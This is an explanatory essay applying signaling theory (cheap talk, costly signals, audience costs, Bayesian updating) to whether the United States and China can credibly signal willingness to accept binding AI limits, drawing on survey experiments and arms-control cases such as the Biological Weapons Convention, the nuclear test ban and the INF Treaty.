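# Costly signals and cheap talk in US and Chinese conduct in AI negotiations

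## How a rival's words and acts can reveal its intentions

The United States and China develop most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments have said at international summits, at the United Nations and to each other that AI must stay safe and under human control. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted a legally binding limit, verifiable by others, on how it develops or uses AI.

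It is hard to tell from outside whether either government would keep a binding limit on AI. Economists and political scientists study this kind of problem in signaling theory, which deals with communication between parties who may have reasons to mislead each other. A sender knows something about itself that a receiver wants to know and has to infer from what the sender says and does. Here the hidden fact is a government's type, which is "willing" if it would keep such a limit and "unwilling" if it would not. Washington and Beijing are each sender and receiver at once, and the same tests apply to both.

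Governments that are willing to accept limits on AI and those that are not both want their rival to think them willing. A willing government wants this because a trusting rival may accept limits in return. An unwilling government wants the same concession, but also so that it can go on building while the rival holds back. We should therefore expect either to declare its support for safe AI. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage warns in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that rivals who cannot show each other that their AI work is unthreatening will cut more corners on safety for fear of falling behind.

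Using only two types is a simplification that makes the logic easier to see. A real government contains factions, and it may be willing to limit AI in nuclear command while refusing any limit on training larger models.

### When cheap talk informs

Cheap talk is a statement that the sender loses nothing by making or going back on. *Cheap Talk*, by the economists Joseph Farrell and Rabin (1996), argues that such statements can still carry information, contrary to a common view. In its example, a job applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally would be unhappy in the one that didn't suit her ability. She tells the truth, and the employer can believe her because a lie would hurt her too. If the demanding job paid better and Sally wanted it whatever her ability, she would claim high ability in either case, so the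 claim would carry no information.

General declarations about AI safety resemble the second version of Sally's interview. Most dealings between states fall somewhere between the two versions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models these intermediate cases with a sender who knows a number on a scale. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, the sender reveals only which range the number falls in.

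Some invented figures show why. Suppose that a government's readiness to accept limits is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and that its rival wants to estimate that number as closely as possible. The government wants the estimate to be 0.1 above the truth. Exact reports cannot work, because every government would add 0.1 and the rival would subtract it again. Two coarse reports, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can work. The rival estimates the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the low report and 0.65 for the high one. A government at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it does not care which report it sends. Every government below 0.3 does better with the low report and every government above 0.3 does better with the high one, so none has a reason to lie.

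If the desire to exaggerate grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero and talk conveys nothing. At 0.1, talk conveys some information, but the flattering report is the vaguer one because it covers seven tenths of the scale. Summit communiqués are often flattering and vague in the same way.

Governments also say what they are going to do, and Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for such statements. A statement is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I'll be at the restaurant at eight" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together.

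A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma is neither self-committing nor self-signaling. In Farrell and Rabin's version, two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the hard worker gets 5. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, and talk cannot change that. In a stag hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 9 each. A hunter who chases rabbits gets 7 if the other does the same and 8 if the other goes after the stag, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The promise "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag wants to do so too. It isn't self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to chase rabbits wants the other to believe it, since he would then get 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise is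 therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin thought his argument had force but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

How much promises of restraint reveal depends on how each government ranks the outcomes. If both would rather race no matter what the other does, such promises carry no information. If each would hold back provided the other did, talk may help them coordinate on restraint, though it will not prove that either is sincere. On narrower matters their interests overlap almost completely. Neither gains if the other mistakes an AI accident for an attack, so a warning over the direct line could deserve belief even though it is cheap talk. The receiver would learn about the accident, but almost nothing about whether the sender would keep to a limit.

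### What makes a signal costly enough

When the interests of sender and receiver diverge, the receiver needs a costly signal, which is a statement or act that an insincere sender would lose too much by imitating. The economist Michael Spence gave the idea its standard form in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), and his arithmetic applies to governments with little change.

Spence imagines two groups of workers. An employer who could tell them apart would pay the less productive group 1 and the more productive group 2. Education doesn't raise anyone's output in this example, and it takes less productive workers twice as much effort. Getting y units costs them y, and costs more productive workers y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everybody else. Less productive workers get no education if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which means y* is above 1. More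 productive workers get y* units if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, and the employer is right to treat education as a sign of productivity.

For governments, let B stand for what a government gains when its rival believes it willing. An act separates the two types if

cost to a willing government < B < cost to an unwilling government.

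In Spence's example B is 1, the difference between the two wages. If the act costs both types less than B, both perform it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs both more than B, neither does. The absolute cost of an act is therefore a poor guide to sincerity, since a government can spend billions on something that an insincere government would also have bought. Spending more doesn't always reveal more, either. Once the threshold passes 1 in Spence's market, it already separates the two types perfectly, and raising it further only burdens the honest workers.

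The condition assumes that both of Spence's groups gain the same amount, B, from the employer's good opinion, but rival governments may gain different amounts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (L. C. R. Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It points out that an aggressive state has more to gain from calming its rivals than a restrained one, because it also gains the chance to dominate them later. An act that costs both types the same amount can separate them only if that cost is smaller than the willing government's gain and larger than the unwilling government's gain. If the unwilling government gains more, no such cost exists.

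Patell and Guest's conclusion applies to an extreme case, in which one country is certain to acquire overwhelming power through AI, and they doubt that this will happen. Patell and Guest think reassurance is easier when adversaries are unsure about American capabilities and aims, since lowering their fear somewhat may be enough. A milder version of the conclusion applies to ordinary limits on AI. The best signals burden an unwilling government more than a willing one, and an equal burden on both is seldom enough.

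### Four ways to pay

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) applied this reasoning to relations between states and described two ways of making a signal costly. A leader can sink costs by incurring them immediately, as when a government mobilizes troops, or tie hands by arranging to incur costs later only if he or she fails to follow through. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Kai Quek (2020) noted that these methods differ both in when the cost is incurred and in whether the sender's later conduct changes it, and that two other combinations are possible.

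| | Later conduct does not change the cost | Later conduct changes the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender pays at the start** | Sunk cost | Reducible cost |
| **Sender pays later** | Installment cost | Tying hands |

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied Quek's scheme to AI. Its examples are useful partly because several would distinguish poorly between types of rival.

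A sunk cost is one that the sender pays when it sends the signal, whatever happens later. CSET's example is large public investment in facilities for testing AI systems, since the money is gone whether or not the government later accepts a limit. But a government unwilling to accept a limit might build the same facilities, because it also wants to know whether its systems work, especially the military ones. The strength of the signal therefore depends on how much the act would cost an unwilling government after subtracting whatever that government gains from it.

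A government ties its hands by making a commitment that it will be penalized for breaking. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models and votes in multilateral bodies. The usual penalty is an audience cost, the political damage that a leader suffers at home or abroad for backing down from a public commitment. A sincere government avoids this penalty because it keeps its word, which makes tying hands attractive. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, and they never bluff with either. Fearon noted that this is puzzling, since real leaders do not always behave that way.

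A public commitment ties a government's hands only if someone is ready to punish it for breaking the commitment. If no voter, ally or court will punish a government for ignoring a UN resolution it voted for, its vote is cheap talk in a formal setting. CSET's category describes the kind of cost a public commitment could carry, but the size of that cost has to be judged case by case.

Governments may also rarely tie their hands at all. Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues from Cold War history that they avoid it. Leaders fear that a commitment they cannot escape will drag them into the wrong war, so they prefer promises with an exit. Reiter writes about promises to fight, where a mistake can lead to nuclear war. But governments may also want an exit from AI commitments, because nobody can say what the technology will do in five years. A willing government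 may want one as much as an unwilling one does, so a missing commitment is weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems.

An installment cost is one that the sender commits to keep paying over time. Quek's example is an American nuclear base abroad. Building the base is a sunk cost, but running it is an installment cost, which he estimates at about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. In CSET's list, the AI counterpart is ongoing accounting of how data centers use their AI chips. This would require money, staff and the loss of some secrecy every year, and a rival would get new evidence each year it continued. But governments can stop, and Quek concedes that when a sender is free to skip later installments, the signal may need to be backed by tied hands, such as a treaty, before anyone relies on it.

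Reducible costs are the least familiar of the four. The sender spends money or effort at the start and can recover some of it later, depending on what it does. Quek's standard example is a government that builds bomb shelters. The shelters repay the expense by saving lives if the government fights, but the money is wasted if it was bluffing. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy announced that he had evacuated the families of American personnel at Guantánamo. The evacuation would hardly have affected the outcome of a battle, but it reduced what the United States stood to lose in a war and so made the threat of war easier to believe.

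For AI limits, a reducible cost has to be one that the sender recovers by holding back. CSET suggests investing in more interpretable models, meaning AI systems whose inner workings people can inspect. A government that intends to live under a limit would recover some of that money because inspectors could check such models more easily. But a government that doesn't would also recover much of it, since engineers want to know why a system fails. Patell and Guest rate reducible costs among the more promising mechanisms for restraint in principle, but acknowledge that the sums might have to be enormous.

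Real acts usually mix these costs. Fearon admitted that pure sunk costs are rare, and his own example, troop mobilization, can also embarrass a leader who later sends the troops home. A law requiring licenses for advanced AI systems would involve a fight in the legislature now, years of enforcement, and political damage if the government later repealed it. Separating these costs shows what makes an act credible. CSET defines costly signals as moves that impose a cost on the sender if it backs down. This definition fits tying hands well but leaves out sunk costs, which a government bears whether or not it backs down.

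### Signals and indices

Some of the best evidence about a state comes from sources other than its messages. Spence took the distinction between signals and indices from the political scientist Robert Jervis, particularly from *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A sender can choose and manipulate its signals, whereas observers trust an index because they think the sender cannot easily fake it. Spence used the term "index" for traits that a job applicant cannot change, such as age. Between states, the term is broader and includes the size of an economy, the range of a missile in a test, and a private order that a spy intercepts.

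Quek gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis. Just before the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy proposing a settlement, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Quek classes the order as a reducible cost. It may also have worked as an index for Khrushchev, because it looked like preparation for war rather than a message to Moscow.

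For AI, plausible indices include the electricity a data center draws, the number of advanced chips a country can make, and what a defense ministry buys. These reveal capability much better than purpose, since a large data center could be used for cancer research or cyberwarfare. An index is also useful only to the extent that the observer believes it can't be faked, and a government that learns what its rival is watching may start to manipulate what the rival sees.

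Private companies do much of the work that a rival observes, which makes a government's intentions harder to read. CSET warns that some signals are unintentional and that firms may see the costs differently from their governments. A company's product launch can look like national policy to the other country. A foreign ministry would also be wrong to count a company's safety pledge as a promise by the state, because the pledge binds the company at most.

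### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Much of the classic work on signals between states concerns threats, which a state uses to convince its rival that it will fight. A government that wants credit for accepting limits instead needs a reassurance signal, which shows peaceful or cooperative aims. Brandon Yoder (2026) compares the two tasks in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* and concludes that reassurance is systematically harder, though not impossible.

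Part of the reason is that even a sincere leader has to give something up to signal restraint. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on it, and he will need the soldiers he sends forward anyway. But a state that holds back from building weapons lacks them when a third country threatens it. Similarly, a government that capped its most capable AI systems would lose their military and economic uses against every country, including those outside the agreement. In the separating condition, the cost to a willing government is therefore well above zero and may exceed B. Willing governments then send only weak signals, or none, and unwilling ones can easily match them.

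Audience costs also lend less credibility to promises of restraint than to threats. Voters may punish a president who threatens a rival and backs down, but it is less clear that they would punish one who breaks a promise of restraint, particularly if they distrust the rival. Yoder notes that allies could punish the sender instead, but only if the sender needs them, they can credibly leave, and they object to the broken promise. An ally that fears China as much as Washington does might welcome the end of US restraint.

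Changes in power also make intentions hard to read, because a state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well while it is weak, whatever it wants in the long run. Yoder writes that American observers struggled to interpret China's cooperation in the early 2000s because a hostile China would also have cooperated, to avoid containment while its economy grew. Threats do not raise the same problem, since a rising state that is ready to fight now will be readier when it is stronger. AI may worsen the problem for both countries, because either could hope to be free within a few years of constraints it now respects. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A country's current conduct may be a poor guide to how it will act once the balance of power changes, and a financial penalty that looks severe now could look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer.

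Yoder adds that an arms control agreement credibly signals good intentions only if it favors the receiver, because a hostile sender might otherwise sign it to gain ground. The same limits on AI can require very different sacrifices from the two governments. A freeze on capabilities at their current level favors whoever is ahead, while a cap that only the leader's systems would reach favors whoever is behind. A government that proposes the version that suits it therefore reveals little about its intentions. Agreeing to the other version would reveal more, but a cautious government will be slowest to do that, whether or not it wants limits.

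An act can also have several possible motives. China's claims in the South China Sea, in Yoder's example, could reflect an interest in natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Some of these motives should worry Washington much more than others, so Beijing has a strong incentive to cite the harmless ones. States that bargain with threats have less reason to hide their priorities, because they want concessions on the issues they care about most. The motives behind AI policy are often just as ambiguous. A rule that makes companies register their models with the state may serve safety, censorship, industrial planning or all three.

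The receiver can reduce what a hostile sender gains by pretending. Yoder points to models in which a wary state does this by keeping up limited opposition no matter how its rival behaves. In the terms used above, this policy lowers B for the unwilling government, so some acts that would have been worth faking no longer are.

### How far one act should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much difference all this makes. Let p be the probability, before the act, that a rival is willing. Let w be the chance that a willing government would perform the act, and u the chance that an unwilling one would. After the act, the probability that the rival is willing is

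pw / (pw + (1 − p)u).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 possible rivals are willing, so the chance that any one of them is willing starts at 30%. A summit offers them a pledge with no penalties or inspections, which 95% of the willing governments and 90% of the unwilling ones would sign. That makes 285 willing signers and 630 unwilling ones, so a rival's signature raises the probability that it is willing from 30% to only 31% (285 in 915).

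Opening some of its largest data centers to foreign inspectors might be an act that 60% of willing governments would take but only 5% of unwilling ones. Then 180 willing governments and 35 unwilling ones would act, and the estimate would rise to 180 in 215, or 84%. The result depends on the ratio of w to u, the shares of willing and unwilling governments that act, which is 12 for the inspections and about 1.06 for the pledge. Signing many pledges hardly helps. Ten of them would raise the estimate only to 42%, even if each were an independent test. They would not be independent, because a government that signs one pledge for appearances, without giving anything up, will sign the next.

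When nearly every government signs a pledge, a refusal can be more informative than a signature. In the example, 15 willing governments and 70 unwilling ones decline the cheap-talk pledge, so the probability that a rival that refuses is willing is 15 in 85, or 18%. A refusal therefore lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, while a signature raises it by only one.

Refusing to join a declaration can reveal a government's intentions, but it does not always do so. The result assumes that unwilling governments refuse twice as often as willing ones. A government may also stay away because it dislikes the host, the wording or multilateral declarations in general. If willing and unwilling governments refuse equally often for such reasons, a refusal does not help distinguish them. Acts that look costly call for the same caution. If 40% of unwilling governments would admit inspectors, because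 they had moved their sensitive work elsewhere and wanted the goodwill, the estimated probability that a government admitting inspectors is willing would be 39% instead of 84%.

The conclusion also depends on how likely the observer thought the rival was to be willing before seeing the act. An observer who starts at only 10%, but agrees with everything else in the original inspection example, ends at 57%. Two reasonable analysts can therefore interpret the same act in the same way and still disagree about whether to trust the government behind it.

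### Five questions for every case

Nobody can measure w and u for a real government. In practice, an analyst can instead ask the same questions about each statement or act, whether it comes from Washington or Beijing.

1. *What does the act cost, and when?* Money is the easiest cost to see and often the least important. Lost military options, lost secrecy and trouble with domestic allies count as well. A deadline that falls after the leader has left office shifts the bill to a successor.

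2. *Would an unwilling government pay it too?* This requires imagining the insincere version of the same government, with the same position in the AI race, and working out what it would do. For a promise to stop doing something that the government had no plans to do, the answer is nearly always yes.

3. *Can the rival observe it?* Restraint that nobody can see may be real, but it reassures no one. Openness has its own price, which CSET describes as a tension between transparency and security. Inspectors who confirm that a model lacks dangerous abilities might also learn how to build a better one. Patell and Guest add that a rival would need confidence both in the properties of the systems it knows about and in the absence of secret ones, and they consider both difficult to verify.

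4. *Does another motive explain it?* Commercial advantage, control over speech, a quarrel with a third country and the wish to slow a competitor can all produce conduct that resembles concern for safety. An act is most informative when it runs against those interests.

5. *How cheaply can it be undone?* A leader can withdraw a statement in an afternoon, while repealing a statute takes votes. Patell and Guest call the underlying worry the type shift problem: leaders change, and leaders change their minds, so a government that is entirely sincere today may be unwilling in three years. Their strongest remedy is a foreclosure guarantee, a measure that removes a state's own ability to do what it promises not to do. They consider it speculative for AI, because developers cannot yet make systems refuse forbidden requests reliably and rivals could not easily confirm that they had.

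## Evidence from experiments and from arms control

Signaling theory assumes that a receiver notices what an act costs the sender and changes its mind accordingly. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which people read about an invented crisis and researchers vary what one country says or does. Arms control also provides evidence, because archives and defectors later revealed what some governments were doing when they signed treaties.

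### How people read costly signals

In December 2017, Quek tested his four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They all read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". In the reducible version, X would recover the whole cost if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

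| Average credibility, by mechanism | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made the threat clearly more credible when it was sunk or reducible, and somewhat more credible when it tied X's hands. The 0.35 rise in credibility for installment costs could easily be due to chance, and Quek suspects that people discount future costs. Low costs helped only when X could recover them. For the other mechanisms, a low-cost threat was rated slightly less credible than a costless one, though that difference could also be due to chance. Fearon conjectured that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender is unwilling to bear the cost of a full one. If the same holds for AI, a small budget for safety testing might earn a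 government no more trust than a statement.

Many people took costless threats seriously. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of those who read about a costless threat found it credible. In signaling games that Quek published in 2016, 51% of online players and 56% of laboratory players gave way to a threat that cost the sender nothing. The more resolute senders were more likely to pay for a signal, as the theory predicts, but receivers gave way equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

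Comparisons between the mechanisms need some caution. The costless threat was in substance the same in all four experiments, but its average score ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 depending on the surrounding wording. That gap is larger than the effect of raising a sunk cost from zero to the maximum. Comparisons within each row are more reliable because only the numbers changed.

Quek's experiments also deal only with threats. Sunk costs may be less convincing as evidence of restraint, since a state that hopes to overpower its rivals later also has reason to incur them. Patell and Guest do see one indirect benefit, because citizens may resent a broken promise more if their leader also wasted money on it.

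Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, presented a crisis scenario to decision makers from the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and to members of the public. Tying hands and sinking costs each made both groups think a country more resolute. The study compared a costly signal with a less costly alternative, so it can show that cost matters but not how costly a signal must be. The politicians differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals. Their general outlook on foreign policy accounted for these differences, while their military and political experience did not. A signal that persuades one foreign minister may therefore fail to persuade another with similar experience.

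Other research suggests that results for the public are a fair guide to elites. Kertzer (2022) compared 162 pairs of elite and public responses to the same experimental treatments and concluded that political scientists overstate the gap between the two groups. A bigger problem may be that governments assess their rivals in committees. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues found that groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information. They studied resolve rather than restraint, but a committee that begins by distrusting a rival may be just as slow to change its mind.

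### Reassurance and the suspicious observer

The experiments closest to the problem of AI limits concern the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Under the deal, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on its nuclear program, and other countries lifted sanctions in return. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used two survey experiments on the American public to test whether costly signals would persuade people that Iran's intentions were benign. The signals changed the minds of suspicious people less than those of people who had needed the least reassurance, which widened the gap in opinion between them.

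Different starting beliefs explain only part of a result like this. In the previous section's invented inspection example, one observer went from 30% to 84% and the other from 10% to 57%, because both thought that only 5% of unwilling governments would admit inspectors. If the more suspicious observer instead thought that 40% would, that observer would move only from 10% to 14%, and the initial gap of 20 percentage points between the two would grow to 70.

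The suspicious observer may be rational, since people with different theories of a rival will estimate that share differently. But an observer can always think of another trick the rival might be playing. Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a sender needs to know something about its audience to reassure it. This suggests that Washington and Beijing should each ask in advance what evidence the other side's skeptics would accept.

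*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) reports matching survey experiments on American and Chinese citizens. It found evidence of a security dilemma, in which each side takes defensive steps without seeing how threatening they look to the other. The pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents. Encouraging people to consider the other side's perspective changed the policies they favored, but often toward escalation, since a person who imagines how the rival sees things may conclude that the rival is about to act.

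### Whether leaders pay for breaking their word

Political scientists have debated for three decades whether anyone punishes leaders who back down. Fearon's 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, made the case that domestic audiences do. In his model, each public step in a crisis makes retreat more politically damaging, so a leader who keeps escalating reveals a readiness to fight. The leader who would suffer more at home for retreating is less likely to retreat. Fearon suggested that democracies have an advantage here because voters can remove their leaders.

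Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that audience costs seldom matter much in real crises. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Foreign autocrats may also pay little attention to a democracy's domestic politics. Kennedy's televised speech during the Cuban missile crisis was one of Fearon's examples, but Snyder and Borghard thought Khrushchev acted as if he did not understand the political risk Kennedy had taken. In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them.

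Historical crises may understate these costs, however. If a threat from a leader with high audience costs is believable, the other side may concede before a crisis begins, leaving historians no crisis to study. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, therefore ran an experiment. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a story about Country A, which objected to a US military base in a neighboring country. In one version, A's leader threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing. In the other, the leader made no threat. The share of participants who thought A's people would approve of their leader was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat.

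The drop was about the same whether A was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points). A threat also raised the share who expected an attack, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. Takei and colleagues infer that both kinds of leader can tie their hands. The results are good evidence that ordinary people can recognize audience costs when a survey asks about them. They are weaker evidence that audience costs made the threats credible, because the study compared a threat with no threat, and a threat might be alarming for other reasons.

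*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) presents a model in which a state with little resolve may bluff if its audience costs are low, then back down when challenged. An observer of AI promises would therefore want to know how large the penalty for breaking one would be, as well as whether a penalty exists. Surveys about fictional countries cannot measure its size.

Whether China's leaders face audience costs is a separate dispute. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats do, because party colleagues or generals can remove them. For this to work, elites must be able to act together against the leader, and foreigners must be able to see that they can. The argument fits China under collective leadership better than China under Xi Jinping, who has concentrated power and had the presidency's two-term limit abolished in 2018. Chinese elites may still be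 able to punish Xi for a failure abroad, but a foreign government would have trouble judging how likely that is.

Jessica Chen Weiss argues that nationalist protests in China are dangerous for Beijing because they can turn against the government and are hard to suppress once they have grown. Beijing can therefore show that it would find concessions difficult by allowing protests, as it did in 1999 after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If it stops them early, it shows that it wants to compromise. Chinese authorities prevented protests in 2001 after a US surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. Weiss considers suppressing protests a reassurance signal because it exposes the government to the charge of being weak toward foreigners.

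Takei and colleagues cite several experiments in China that also point to audience costs. In one, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese leaders could reduce public disapproval of a retreat, for example by appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation. A government with strong influence over the media is well placed to make such appeals. All this work concerns leaders who back down from a confrontation, not leaders who break a promise of restraint.

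### The Biological Weapons Convention

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States was already destroying its stockpile. Soon after signing, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly helped to turn anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. The Soviet program came to employ tens of thousands of people. Signing the convention therefore did not distinguish a government that was giving up its biological weapons from one that was about to expand its program.

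An observer who applied the previous section's five questions to the Soviet Union's 1972 signature of the Biological Weapons Convention would have given it little weight. Signing carried almost no risk for Moscow, because the convention had no inspectors and a country that suspected cheating could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A government that planned to cheat had good reason to sign, since the ban would restrain its honest rivals. Other countries could not easily see what Moscow did next, because a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. Moscow could also break the treaty without the embarrassment of withdrawing from it.

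Even a fatal accident did not settle whether the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and outsiders could not investigate properly until after the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons program in 1992.

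Soviet officials found American restraint just as hard to believe. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the United States was still running a secret program of its own. Nixon's decision was real, but Soviet officials could not check it and could easily find a self-interested motive for it, since a country with thousands of nuclear weapons had little use for germs and much to gain if poorer countries gave them up. The United States later helped keep the convention without inspections by rejecting a draft protocol in 2001 that would have added them, partly to protect its own biodefense and commercial secrets.

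### China and the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on September 24, 1996. China, the United States, Russia, Britain and France signed that day. As of late 2026, neither China nor the United States has ratified it, and it cannot take effect until they and several other states do.

Johnston has made the best-known argument that signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was costly for China, notably in his book *Social States* (2008). China had conducted 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would lock in an American lead in warhead design and make it harder for China to develop smaller, more modern weapons. Johnston saw no material reward or threat of sanctions large enough to explain why Beijing accepted this. He thought Chinese leaders had signed largely because they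 did not want to be seen blocking a treaty with such wide support.

Skeptics point out that China kept testing during the negotiations, about twice a year, and carried out its last announced test on July 29, 1996, less than two months before it signed the treaty. By then it may have had the warhead designs it needed for its next generation of missiles. On this view, China gave up less by signing than the comparison of test numbers suggests, and the treaty also held back India, a neighbor that had tested only once. Chinese negotiators had also worked to make on-site inspections harder to start, and the final text requires 30 votes in a 51-member council to approve one.

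Johnston's explanation is also only partly reassuring. If China signed to protect its image, the signature shows that Beijing will give something up for international approval, but not that it favors limits on nuclear weapons for their own sake. A state can protect its image by signing and then delaying ratification. The signature was also fairly easy to undo, because a state's duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed ends once the state makes clear that it will not ratify.

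China's failure to ratify the nuclear test ban treaty is weak evidence of bad faith, however, because the United States has not ratified it either. President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign, but the Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. After that, China had little reason to bind itself without the United States even if it was willing to accept the ban, and if it was unwilling, it could use the Senate's vote as an excuse.

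Stopping nuclear tests is a more informative signal than signing the test-ban treaty. Neither government announced another nuclear explosion for more than 25 years after 1996. Each further year without one was a kind of installment cost, probably a higher one for China, which had less test data to use in computer simulations. Outsiders can check for all but very small explosions with a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, so the remaining doubt is about the small ones. In 2020 the US State Department raised concerns about activity at China's Lop Nur test site, although it did not show that China had broken the ban. Inspectors could visit the site only if the treaty were in force.

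### Gorbachev's inspections and troop cuts

Signing these two treaties did not distinguish willing governments from unwilling ones. Soviet conduct in the late 1980s did more to change minds, though the first attempt failed. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, began a halt to Soviet nuclear tests that lasted about 18 months, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed it as propaganda and continued testing.

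The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, was harder to dismiss. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. For decades Moscow had refused most on-site inspections, calling them a cover for spying. Under the treaty, American inspectors counted missiles at Soviet bases and watched crews destroy them. For the first three years, they could also make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. They kept a permanent watch outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

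The treaty would have been a sacrifice for a hostile Soviet government, which would have given up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Inspectors would probably have caught any large attempt to keep them. But such a government could still have had reasons to accept. The treaty removed American Pershing II missiles, which could strike Soviet territory from West Germany within minutes of launch. Nixon and his former secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, warned in 1987 that removing the missiles could leave Western Europe more exposed to the Soviet Union's larger conventional army.

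On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total, within two years, and he asked for nothing in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. The cuts in those countries would total 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks. Across Eastern Europe and the European part of the Soviet Union, they would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

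The speech was only a promise, but it covered the forces that the Soviet Union would have needed for a surprise attack on Western Europe and had used to control its allies. Western governments could watch the tanks leave, and the first left Hungary in April 1989. A government planning to attack or intimidate its neighbors would have lost much more from these withdrawals than one with no such plans.

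The political scientist Andrew Kydd uses this period as his main example of successful reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, a trustworthy state proves itself by making a concession that an exploitative state would refuse. The concession must also be small enough for the state to bear if its rival takes advantage. Kydd argues that the INF Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the cuts of 1988 and Gorbachev's refusal to save the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989 met this standard. Western leaders and publics came to trust the Soviet Union as these acts accumulated.

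The timing broadly supports Kydd. Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, but when a reporter in Moscow brought this up in the spring of 1988, he answered that he had been talking about another time. By then, though, he and Gorbachev had met repeatedly, and their personal impressions may have mattered as much as the missiles. In a 2014 book that Takei and colleagues cite against the standard theory, Yarhi-Milo found that experienced leaders rely more on their existing beliefs and intuitions than on an adversary's signals.

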